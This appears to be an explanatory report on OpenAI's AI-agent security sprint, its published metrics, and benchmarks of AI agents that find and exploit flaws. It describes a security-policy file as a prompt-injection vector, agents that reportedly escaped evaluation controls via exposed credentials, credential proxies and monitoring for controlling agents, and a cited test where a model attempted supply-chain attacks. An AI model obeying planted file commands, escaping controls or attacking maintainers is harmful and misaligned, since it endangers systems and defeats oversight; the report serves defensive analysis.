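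A file called SECURITY.md holds knowledge about a particular system. skills.sh's *define-security-policy* (2026), another public copy of OpenAI's instructions, lists what such a file should cover: the system's boundary, its threat model, the security properties that must always hold, what counts as a finding and what is out of scope. Agents at all five stages read the file and add what they learn. In the invented case, they might add that the preview server must never fetch an internal address, even if it is forwarded to one. When engineers later build a video preview feature, an agent reviewing the code will know to check for the same mistake.

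OpenAI expects this to save work, because later runs can focus on changes and remaining risks. But agents could also rely on an error in the file. For example, an engineer might mark the preview server out of scope because it has no access to the internal network. If someone later gives it that access and forgets to update the file, agents may skip the server in every run.

An attacker who edited the file could do this on purpose, or add a line ordering agents to ignore a flaw. OpenAI's instructions describe the file as "policy context, not executable instructions", meaning that agents should use it as information and not obey commands in it. Similarly, OpenAI lets agents dismiss a finding because of a note on an earlier false positive only if the reason still holds under the current protections. AI models sometimes confuse information with commands, so these rules reduce the risk but do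 not remove it.

### Keeping control of the agents

The Defense Factory would be a tempting target. Its agents can read source code and lists of unfixed vulnerabilities, and some of them use models that OpenAI has trained to refuse very little. According to OpenAI's playbook, the agents that escaped its evaluation controls in the Hugging Face incident used exposed credentials and a chain of vulnerabilities to get further into connected systems.

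The central part of the system is the control plane, the software that starts the test environments, enforces policy and manages passwords and other secrets. It includes a credential proxy. OpenAI does not explain how the proxy works, but such a proxy usually takes an agent's request to a service, adds the password and passes the request on. The agent never sees the password, so it can't leak it or use it for something else, even if an attacker tricks the agent.

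Each environment has its own identity, which should make it easier to limit what the environment can reach and to trace what happened in it. A monitoring program runs on the machine that hosts the environment, and OpenAI also audits the agents' actions. In the invented test, the agent has no reason to open any internal page except the fake one. If it tries to open a real one, the network should block the attempt and the monitoring should record it. OpenAI has not said who would respond to such an attempt or how quickly. It is unclear whether the 30-minute rule for its research environments applies here.

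Without such an environment, an agent may have far more access than it needs. When customers run OpenAI's command-line scanner on their own computers, it has the same permissions as the user and does not ask for approval. OpenAI therefore advises them to remove unrelated credentials first and store the results somewhere private.

### More work without more permissions

OpenAI began with small batches that people reviewed, and removed repeated manual steps as it came to trust the results. OpenAI says it treated how much work agents did and which changes they could make as separate questions.

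If an agent has rated 20 findings and the reviewers agree with nearly all its ratings, it would be reasonable to give it 2,000 more. It may get 100 of them wrong, but the ratings change nothing in the product, and people can correct them. Good ratings are much weaker evidence that the agent should be allowed to change network rules. A single wrong rule could shut down a service or open it to attackers, even if the agent makes only one change a month.

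Brockman recommends a similar path to companies that want agents to handle security alerts. At first, an agent only reads, for example by reviewing alerts that staff have already resolved, and a person makes every decision. The agent then comments on proposed code changes, and later sorts live alerts. In the last stage, it may close alerts without asking, but only for narrowly defined types of false positive. OpenAI likewise keeps automatic reopening off and requires somebody to approve new entries in the issue tracker.

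The two questions are somewhat related, though. If agents go from writing 10 patches a week to 300, their permissions stay the same, but the engineers who review the patches have 30 times as many to read. The engineers will either fall behind or start to skim, and then the agents are in effect deciding more than before. Brockman advises keeping human review for "consequential changes" and removing unnecessary delays elsewhere.

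OpenAI has not defined which changes are consequential. A change's size is a poor guide to its importance, since a one-line change to a login page can matter more than a rewrite of an internal report. OpenAI's descriptions of the process are also slightly inconsistent. It says in one place that people review consequential changes, and in another that every fix goes through human review before deployment. OpenAI has not said how much time its engineers spent on each patch, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews in the sprint were.

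## What the previous sprint found: OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published about ten numbers on the previous sprint, but not how many vulnerabilities it found. Most of the numbers are percentages given without totals. The last number in this table comes from OpenAI's November announcement, and the others come from its *Defense Factory* page.

| Figure | What it counts | What OpenAI has not said |
|---|---|---|
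| 250+ | People who took part | How much time they spent |
| 100+ | Service areas that the sprint covered | How many service areas there are |
| 53 | Urgent or high-priority issues that staff closed on the first day | How many of them staff already knew about |
| 37% | Findings that turned out to be duplicates | How many findings there were |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced in a running copy | Whether this is a share of all findings |
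| 0.81% | False positives left after dynamic validation | Who checked, and how |
| 90.6% | Ownership assignments that teams accepted | What the rate was before |
| 100% | Share of the repair work that relied on Codex | How many patches engineers rejected |
| 0.53% | Fixes that engineers rolled back, or undid | How many fixes there were |
| 25% | Product engineers who took part | How many product engineers it has |

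### People and systems

The 250 people and the 25% of product engineers probably describe the same sprint, but no source states this, including EconoTimes, which reported the 25%. Judging by its September 3 post about Daybreak, OpenAI published the *Defense Factory* page that week. It does not seem to have announced another sprint between then and November, though it could have held one quietly.

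If it was the same sprint, OpenAI has at most about 1,000 product engineers, because 250 is a quarter of 1,000 and some of the 250 people worked in security or research. This upper limit is rough, since "250+" could mean 290.

The number of people is a poor measure of effort. If 250 people work full time for two weeks, they do about ten years of one person's work, but if they each spend one afternoon, they do about six months. Sottiaux's order to put the sprint ahead of nearly everything else suggests that many people spent more than an afternoon on it, but OpenAI hasn't published how many hours they worked or how long the sprint lasted.

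The 100 service areas are just as hard to judge, because they could be almost everything OpenAI runs or only a third of it. It is also unclear what counted as covering an area. Agents may have attacked a running copy of one service and only read the code of another. Coverage by reading code alone was probably common, because OpenAI began dynamic validation with a limited selection of services.

OpenAI also tested and strengthened the isolation of its research environments in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The sprint's figures don't separate research systems from products, so they can't be used to compare the security of the two.

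### The first day

OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues in one day, but staff may have known about many of them already, since the sprint's shared backlog started with existing findings. The total therefore may not reflect how well AI finds new issues. Brockman advises other companies to work through their backlogs too, including old scanner results, security tickets and bug bounty reports.

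Suppose a team has known for months that an internal tool accepts weak passwords, but has always put product work first. On the first morning of a sprint, the team finally has time and fixes the tool. The company is safer, since an attacker can use an old flaw just as well as a new one, but the credit belongs mostly to the managers who cleared the team's schedule. It is also slightly worrying if dozens of serious issues that staff could close within a day were open the day before.

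The ratings are another reason for caution, because the agents' severity labels were presumably least reliable on the first day, before OpenAI refined its rubric. Some of the 53 issues might have received a lower priority a few weeks later. Staff may have rated others long before the sprint, and those ratings could be more accurate.

There is also no figure for an ordinary day to compare with. Closing 53 would be a huge increase if OpenAI's teams usually close two such issues a day, but a much smaller one if they usually close 30.

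A later version of the page charts urgent and high-priority reports over five full weeks, scaled to the busiest week. The chart includes only selected reports that OpenAI's records list as done or resolved, and OpenAI did not explain how it selected them. Even if the chart included every report, a quiet week might mean that few serious flaws remained, or that the remaining ones took longer to fix.

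### What could happen to 1,000 findings

If a sprint started with 1,000 findings, OpenAI's 37% duplicate rate would mean 370 were duplicates and 630 were distinct. The 1,000 is invented for illustration, and the real number could be much larger or smaller.

OpenAI wrote that "19.5% of findings were reproduced at runtime", which could mean 19.5% of all findings, of the distinct ones, or only of those that agents could test. For the last case, suppose agents could run the necessary software for 400 of the 630.

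| If 19.5% is a share of | Findings reproduced | Share of the 630 distinct findings |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 findings | 195 | 31% |
| The 630 distinct findings | About 123 | 19.5% |
| The 400 findings that agents could test | 78 | 12% |

The published percentage could therefore mean either 195 or 78 confirmed vulnerabilities. OpenAI's description of the process doesn't show which is correct, because agents reproduce findings and check for duplicates in the same stage. If they reproduced some findings before removing duplicates, the 195 could include several reports of the same flaw, in which case there would be fewer distinct vulnerabilities.

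The number of duplicates also depends on a definition. When five agents report the same flaw, a company can keep one report and count the other four as duplicates, or it can count all five. The example uses the first method, which is the usual one. If OpenAI counted every report in a group as a duplicate, and every group had five reports, the 370 duplicates would represent 74 flaws, and there would be 704 distinct findings instead of 630.

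Whichever total is right, the agents were not necessarily wrong about all of the other 80%. Some of those findings may be duplicates, agents probably disproved others, and some may be real vulnerabilities in services that nobody could copy. OpenAI keeps the results, so it could presumably say how many there were of each.

A low percentage isn't necessarily bad, either. If a company tells its agents to report anything suspicious, most findings will fail the test, but the agents will miss fewer problems. This is practical as long as the testing is done by agents rather than engineers, who used to have to spend an hour on every report.

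### False positives and missed flaws

After dynamic validation, OpenAI had a false-positive rate of 0.81%. In the example, that is one or two mistakes among 195 confirmed findings, or one among 123. If the figure is accurate, it is probably the sprint's most impressive result, because engineers are less likely to ignore reports that are almost always right.

OpenAI did not specify which of the term's two common meanings it used. Security teams often use it for the share of reports that are wrong, while statisticians use it for the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags. If 450 of the 630 distinct findings were harmless, the statistical meaning would give about four mistakes, or roughly 2% of 195 confirmed findings, which would still be very good.

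How OpenAI recognized a mistake matters more. The figure deserves a lot of trust if a second group of experts examined every confirmed finding. But if OpenAI counted only the findings that engineers sent back, it would have missed any false positive that an engineer patched without questioning it. An attack that works in a test copy also might not work on the live product.

The rate also doesn't measure recall, the share of the vulnerabilities present that a search finds. Suppose agents confirm 123 findings, of which 122 are real and one is a false positive. The false-positive rate is 0.81%, as in OpenAI's sprint, no matter how many vulnerabilities the agents missed. They have found 81% of the vulnerabilities if the company's systems contain 150, but only 8% if the systems contain 1,500.

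Strict validation can reduce recall, because agents set aside real vulnerabilities that they can't reproduce. A company that published only its false-positive rate would appear to improve each time it made validation stricter. Researchers can measure recall in controlled tests, where they know which flaws are present, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in OpenAI's systems.

#### Estimating what is left

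A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate the number of missed flaws without such a list. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose OpenAI's agents and Cathedral's researchers search the same system without sharing results. The agents find 60 vulnerabilities and the researchers find 40, with 30 found by both. The agents found three-quarters of the vulnerabilities that the researchers found. If they also found three-quarters of all the vulnerabilities, the system contains about 80. The two groups found 70 in total, so about ten are still undiscovered.

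The method assumes that the two searches find flaws independently. Both groups will use OpenAI's models, so their results will probably overlap more than those of independent searches would, making the estimate too low. It could still be useful as a minimum.

The 37% duplicate rate can't be used this way because OpenAI has not said whether the duplicates came from separate searches, from one agent that reported the same flaw repeatedly, or from old reports in the backlog.

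### Owners and fixes

The share of agents' ownership assignments that teams accepted rose to 90.6% after OpenAI gave the agents better information about services and teams. If agents assigned 123 confirmed vulnerabilities at this rate, teams would accept about 111 and 12 would still need an owner. Those 12 could include some of the most important vulnerabilities, because systems without a clear owner tend to be neglected.

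The agents' contribution is hard to judge because people handled the ambiguous cases and OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate. An increase from 85% would be modest, while one from 40% would save a large company a lot of time. A team may also accept an issue and then leave it in a queue for weeks, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how quickly teams fixed their flaws.

The only figure OpenAI published on the fixes themselves was the share that engineers rolled back, 0.53%. The low rate is good evidence that the fixes seldom caused serious trouble in the product. Such trouble was a reasonable concern because Codex wrote all the fixes.

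However, a fix can fail without causing any trouble. Customers of the online shop would not notice that its invoice patch had missed the PDF link, so nobody would have a reason to roll it back. Engineers may also correct a bad patch with a second patch instead of rolling back the first, and a fix installed yesterday has had little time to cause problems.

The engineers who reviewed the patches may deserve much of the credit as well. If they rejected half of Codex's patches, the bad ones never reached the product and couldn't be rolled back. OpenAI has not published the rejection rate or the rollback rate for human-written patches.

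### The smallest possible totals

The two smallest percentages imply minimums for the missing totals. A false-positive rate of 0.81% requires at least 123 checked findings, because one false positive in 122 would round to 0.82%. (The example also uses 123, but only by coincidence.) A rollback rate of 0.53% requires at least 187 fixes. These minimums assume that OpenAI rounded normally and calculated the false-positive rate as a share of confirmed findings and the rollback rate as a share of fixes.

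These figures are minimums, and the real totals may be many times higher. They make it unlikely that the sprint produced only a few dozen repairs, but they don't show how many repairs were important or how many fixed flaws that agents had found during the sprint.

The totals also affect how reliable the percentages are. If the 0.81% represents one mistake in 123 findings, it depends heavily on luck, and a rate of 2% or 3% in the next sprint would not be surprising. If it represents 81 mistakes in 10,000, the same process should produce a rate close to 0.81% again.

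### What OpenAI withheld, and what it could publish

OpenAI has not published the total number of findings or vulnerabilities, a breakdown by severity, the cost, or figures for an earlier period. Without those earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the sprint worked better than OpenAI's usual methods. OpenAI chose which results to release, and it sells the models and tools that produced them. It could make the sprint look good without inventing anything, by leaving out disappointing numbers.

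OpenAI's playbook recommends that other companies measure where agents can test their systems, whether engineers can trust the findings, where findings get stuck, whether fixes close security gaps faster without breaking services, and how much effort and money the work takes. The figures from OpenAI's own sprint cover the quality of findings fairly well but the other subjects only in part, with nothing on speed beyond the first day or on money.

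There are good reasons to withhold some information. A description of an unfixed flaw could show attackers how to exploit it. Even after a repair, the details can reveal how a company arranges its networks or which mistakes its engineers tend to make. Flaws in shared software can also put other organizations at risk. When researchers found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, OpenAI and its partners helped prepare protections before the flaws became public, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of October 21.

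A company may also worry about press coverage. If OpenAI announced that it had found 2,000 vulnerabilities and a competitor announced 50, many people would conclude that the competitor was safer, when it may have just searched less. Totals can mislead in this way, but that is a reason to explain them, and it has little to do with security.

Outsiders can't reconstruct the totals from public records. Known vulnerabilities often get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalog. OpenAI generally doesn't assign these numbers to flaws on its own servers, which it can fix without asking customers to install anything, and it never assigns them to misconfigurations. Most sprint findings would probably fall into one of these two groups.

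OpenAI is much more open about other people's software than about its own. It reports that its program for open-source projects has covered 41 codebases, identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143. That is only a little over half of the patches so far, which isn't entirely flattering but makes the figures more informative. An earlier page on the program, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, gave rough counts for 19 projects and held back some details until testing, repairs and disclosure had progressed.

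OpenAI also has totals for its scanning tool, Codex Security. SecurityWeek reported that reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes across over 30,000 code repositories since March, and that another 500,000 findings had been resolved automatically. Such totals are safer to publish because they combine many customers' code. A single company's figure can still be harmless if it covers the whole company and is published after the repairs. According to the playbook, Ramp, a financial technology company, has said it fixed about 100 issues in six days with the help of agents.

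OpenAI could probably publish the following without helping attackers:

- The number of findings, distinct findings and confirmed vulnerabilities, including how many of the confirmed ones were new.
- The number of repaired vulnerabilities at each level of severity.
- The number of fixes that somebody verified in the live product, and the typical time from finding to verified fix.
- The share of its systems that agents could test in a running copy.
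- The staff hours and computing costs.
- The same figures for the months before the sprint.

A breakdown by system would be riskier. An attacker would learn very little if OpenAI revealed that agents could test 70% of its systems, but would know where to start if OpenAI named the other 30%.

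## Controlled tests of AI agents that look for security flaws

OpenAI's figures on the previous sprint don't include recall, the share of existing flaws that the agents found. Testers can measure recall in a controlled test by planting flaws and counting how many the agents find. They can also give agents and professionals the same target for the same number of hours, then compare the results and the costs.

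### Planted flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the organizers' records and the teams' code. Several of these researchers had worked on the competition or for competing teams, including the winner, so they knew the systems well but were not neutral.

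The final used 24 open-source programs with 63 known flaws. The organizers had written most of the flaws by hand, so those could not have been in the AI models' training data. For 30 flaws, the systems received a recent code change that contained the flaw. For the other 33, they had to search the whole program, which in one case had 4.9 million lines of code. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on AI models.

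DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA in one place describes it as a share of the flaws found, which would be 80%.

A company would normally run one system, not seven, so its recall would be lower. The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 79.6 points for proving that flaws existed, at no more than two points per proof, so its system must have proved at least 40 flaws. If the organizers already knew about all 40, that would be 63% of the known flaws. The last-place system proved one flaw.

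To see what AI added, Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing without it. Fuzzing is an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something goes wrong. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Fifteen of those 22 were in recent code changes, so AI models seem especially useful when somebody has already narrowed the search.

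Many of the misses came from poor engineering. Preparing one large program for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another system ran out of memory and produced 1,200 proofs, all of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

Some systems also found real flaws and then discarded them. One flaw crashed its program only on the second try, so systems that tested each finding once rejected it. Five flaws were in the same function, and some systems mistook them for duplicates. OpenAI's Defense Factory could lose real vulnerabilities in the same ways.

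#### False alarms, bad patches and cost

Most teams' proofs were correct more than 80% of the time, but third-placed Theori's were correct only 62% of the time. The organizers also sent out 13 reports from a traditional scanner, five of which were false. Among the systems that judged every report, the best two got 10 and 9 right. Team Atlanta's system accepted two of the five false reports.

Patches were a bigger problem. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, as were 21% of those from Trail of Bits, which came second. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler coding agents proof of each flaw and asked them for patches. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and rejected 38% of those from Anthropic's Claude Code and 46% of those from the other agent. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colors at the edges. OpenAI's low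 rollback rate doesn't rule out mistakes like this. The agents in these tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

DARPA's best-known cost figure is $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof, patch, judgment of a scanner report or bundle of linked results as a task, so one flaw could produce several. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 known flaws they found. This overstates the cost for a single system, because several teams paid to find the same flaws. The winner found at least 40 flaws on a budget of $135,000, which no team spent in full, so it spent at most about $3,400 per flaw, including the patches.

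The competition is weaker evidence about some flaws that matter to a company like OpenAI, because a system had to prove a flaw by making a program behave abnormally, for example by crashing it. The online shop's invoice page doesn't crash when it shows a customer somebody else's invoice. All seven winning systems were also largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on the competition's cloud setup, according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

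### Agents against professionals: the ARTEMIS study

A university network is closer to what a sprint has to search, because nobody designed its flaws. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Stanford researchers, tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents all started with a student's level of access, and the researchers counted up to ten hours of work.

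The researchers built one of the agents themselves. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that divides up the work, helper agents that run in parallel and a module that checks findings before submission. They ran it once with OpenAI's GPT-5 alone and once with a mix of models from several companies. A scoring formula rewarded serious and technically difficult findings:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
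|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals when it used a mix of models. Codex, which used the same GPT-5 model as the weaker ARTEMIS run, beat only two and stopped in less than 20 minutes. The software around a model can therefore matter a lot. Two other agents refused the task, and another got stuck early.

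Seven of ARTEMIS' 22 findings were false alarms, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS treated a redirect to the login page as a successful login. These errors occurred despite the checking module, so a company can't assume that automatic validation will bring its false-positive rate as low as the 0.81% that OpenAI reported.

Nobody knows how many flaws the network contained, so the study can't measure recall exactly. But the professionals found 49 different flaws between them, while the better ARTEMIS run found only nine. Most of those 49 were each found by only one or two people. This is a good reason to use several searchers with different habits, as OpenAI plans to do with Cathedral.

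Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked with text commands, reported some minor problems with the same interface and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their web browsers would not open its page.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, succeeding in eight of 20 attempts. Its main difficulty had been identifying where to look. Engineers in a sprint can help with that, for example by directing an agent to an old program that they know still handles logins.

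#### What the agents cost

The study's headline cost of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that the researchers gave as average pay for an American penetration tester. If the hourly cost was constant, each valid finding in the first ten hours cost about $30 for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed version. At $60 an hour, the professionals' valid findings would have cost about $87 each.

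These figures leave out the researcher who watched the agents constantly and the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network. The agents never left their permitted area, but a company that wanted the same supervision would have to pay for it. The IT staff also knew about the study and approved some actions that the network's defenses would normally have blocked. Each version ran only once, so luck may also have affected the ranking.

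### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent starts with some access and has to carry out a long attack, so its success depends on planning and combining weaknesses as well as finding them.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier ranges, simulates an attack on a small company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database, and may use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, The Decoder reported in *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

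AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol later did best in the comparison that The Decoder reported. But these networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency.

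AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for the hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, the range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building it. AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time.

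GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

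This is a large improvement in a few months. Twelve successes in 12 runs are too many to explain by luck, but they don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

Some conditions made the attack easier. AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is reasonable when measuring ability and similar to the access trusted defenders get. Thesis9 also reported that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. It is unclear how much the error helped.

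The result is weaker evidence about recall than it may seem, because an attacker needs only one route to the goal. If a network has ten routes, an agent that finds the same one in every run gets a perfect score, but a defender who relied on that agent would leave nine open. A range also doesn't measure false alarms the way a sprint must. An agent that tries 50 bad ideas before one works still succeeds on a range, but engineers who received all 50 as findings would soon stop reading them.

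### From puzzles to real products

OpenAI's older scores come from much smaller tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 27% of its challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November.

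Tests of this sort have since become too easy to distinguish the best models. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of short security tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed a limit on tokens. AISI estimates that each of the six would take an expert at least eight hours. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another public test, ExploitBench.

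OpenAI has said only that the next sprint will use "our models". If these include GPT-6 Astra, the most informative figures may be those in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber test uses current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
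|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34. The difficulty levels Irregular assigned in advance weren't very accurate, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Astra had an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in small, well-defined tasks, but it failed most of the challenges with real products. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

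These percentages don't measure recall either, because the challenges have no planted flaws. If the model fails a challenge, it may have missed a vulnerability, or the product may be secure against that attack.

### Would the results carry over to an AI lab?

Success on one test target may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on The Last Ones but failed every run on Zero Energy. OpenAI's infrastructure differs from each of these test targets in several ways, some of which make an agent's work harder and some easier.

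#### Size and unusual systems

A large company has far more machines than the 20 in The Last Ones, and probably many more connections between them. Agents can search in parallel, which helps them cover a larger network. ARTEMIS used up to eight helpers at once, and OpenAI could run many more. But extra agents won't help much if they all overlook the same thing or abandon a promising lead after reporting something minor.

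Unusual software may be a bigger obstacle. In the AI Cyber Challenge, some programs that differed slightly from the standard setup stopped the systems from working properly, even though the systems' developers had prepared for months. An AI lab has custom software for training models and moving data between thousands of processors. Models have probably been trained on little public code like it, and test copies are difficult to build. Engineers can help with both problems during a sprint, but low token bills don't include their time.

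The closest published comparison is AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes the institute's own two-week sprint. Its staff used several models to attack a separate copy of the cloud platform its researchers use. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or credentials.

The agents found several critical flaws, including a five-step attack path that gave one user access to other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the path for less than £150, and tokens for all the models cost less than £1,000 in total. AISI did not publish the number of flaws or the staff hours. It also had no list of planted flaws to check against, so the share of flaws the agents found is unknown. But the sprint is good evidence that agents can find serious problems in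 a research platform that its owners know well.

#### Active defenders

In a real attack, security staff may notice the intruder and cut off its access. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Astra scored hardly better than Sol on evasion, so it may do worse against a lab with alert staff than its success on Zero Energy suggests.

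Setting off alarms matters less in a sprint, whose purpose is to find flaws. Staff can let the agents continue after an alarm and learn from both the flaw and the alarm. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system reported none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of their more aggressive behavior, such as repeated attempts to use other credentials. An agent that is easy to detect can therefore still be useful to a defender, especially if it goes undetected and so reveals a gap in monitoring.

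#### Access to the source code

OpenAI's agents can read the code of its systems, which most attackers can't. The competing AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also had the code they were testing. Some flaws could be triggered only by inputs so specific that random changes would almost never produce them, but AI models could work out the right format by reading the code. The ARTEMIS agents and the professionals mostly had to judge the university's systems from the outside.

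In AISI's sprint, this advantage had a drawback. Reading code produced the most reports labeled "high" or "critical", but many of the flaws were less serious than the models rated them or impossible to exploit. Some reports described risks that the engineers had accepted on purpose. Reading code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because only experienced engineers could sort the reports. Agents that could test suspected flaws on the running copy gave more conclusive results. OpenAI's combination of code access and dynamic validation should therefore work better than code access alone, at least for systems that OpenAI can copy.

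None of these tests measures the recall of a late-2026 model on a large private network. OpenAI could measure it by asking a few engineers to plant realistic flaws in a test copy of the network before the next sprint, without telling the people who run the search. If the agents and Cathedral's researchers found 45 of 50, OpenAI would have some reason to think they had also found most of the real flaws of the same types. The planted flaws would need to include wrong permissions and forgotten accounts as well as coding mistakes, or the result would overstate recall.

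## AI searches for flaws in software already in use

In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its staff, to open-source software for five days, according to *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. They used OpenAI's models, and their work began the program Patch the Planet. The week was much like an internal sprint, except that the engineers worked on other people's code. The maintainers of each project, often volunteers, decided which fixes to accept.

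### Patch the Planet

The first week covered 19 projects, including the Python language and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers found hundreds of bugs. They publicly submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issues (problem reports). By June 22, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix.

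These counts leave out many security reports because several projects receive them privately. The 37 merged changes also include some that repaired no vulnerability, such as a clearer confirmation message for administrators and new features for a cryptography library.

The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, were especially fast. One flaw in the library involved cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in. A program that saved its cookies and reloaded them could send them to more web addresses than it should. Trail of Bits privately reported this and several related flaws, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours.

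The models saved a lot of preparation time. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then OpenAI's specialized security model, set up a fuzzing lab for a heavily reviewed library in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. The engineers also used Codex to compare cryptography libraries that should behave identically. If one library accepts a security certificate and another rejects it, one of them is probably wrong.

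OpenAI wrote that engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models produce many false positives. Without guidance, the models also tended to rate everything as critical. A project's own security documents helped with both problems, which supports OpenAI's decision to give its agents a written policy for each system.

The program has grown since June. An undated tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. Engineers have written patches for 679 of the issues, and maintainers have merged 472. About 23% of issues now have a merged patch, up from about 17% in OpenAI's smaller and presumably earlier tally, but two-thirds still have no patch.

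The same page quotes nine maintainers, all of them pleased. One had already received a professional audit and countless AI audit reports, yet the program found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another wrote that other AI reports are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Trail of Bits, which OpenAI pays for this work, selected the quotes and left out the names, so readers can't tell from them how many maintainers were disappointed. Even the pleased maintainers had a lot left to do, and one expected to need "a while to get through them all".

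### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a larger search, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

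Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to forge a certificate and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

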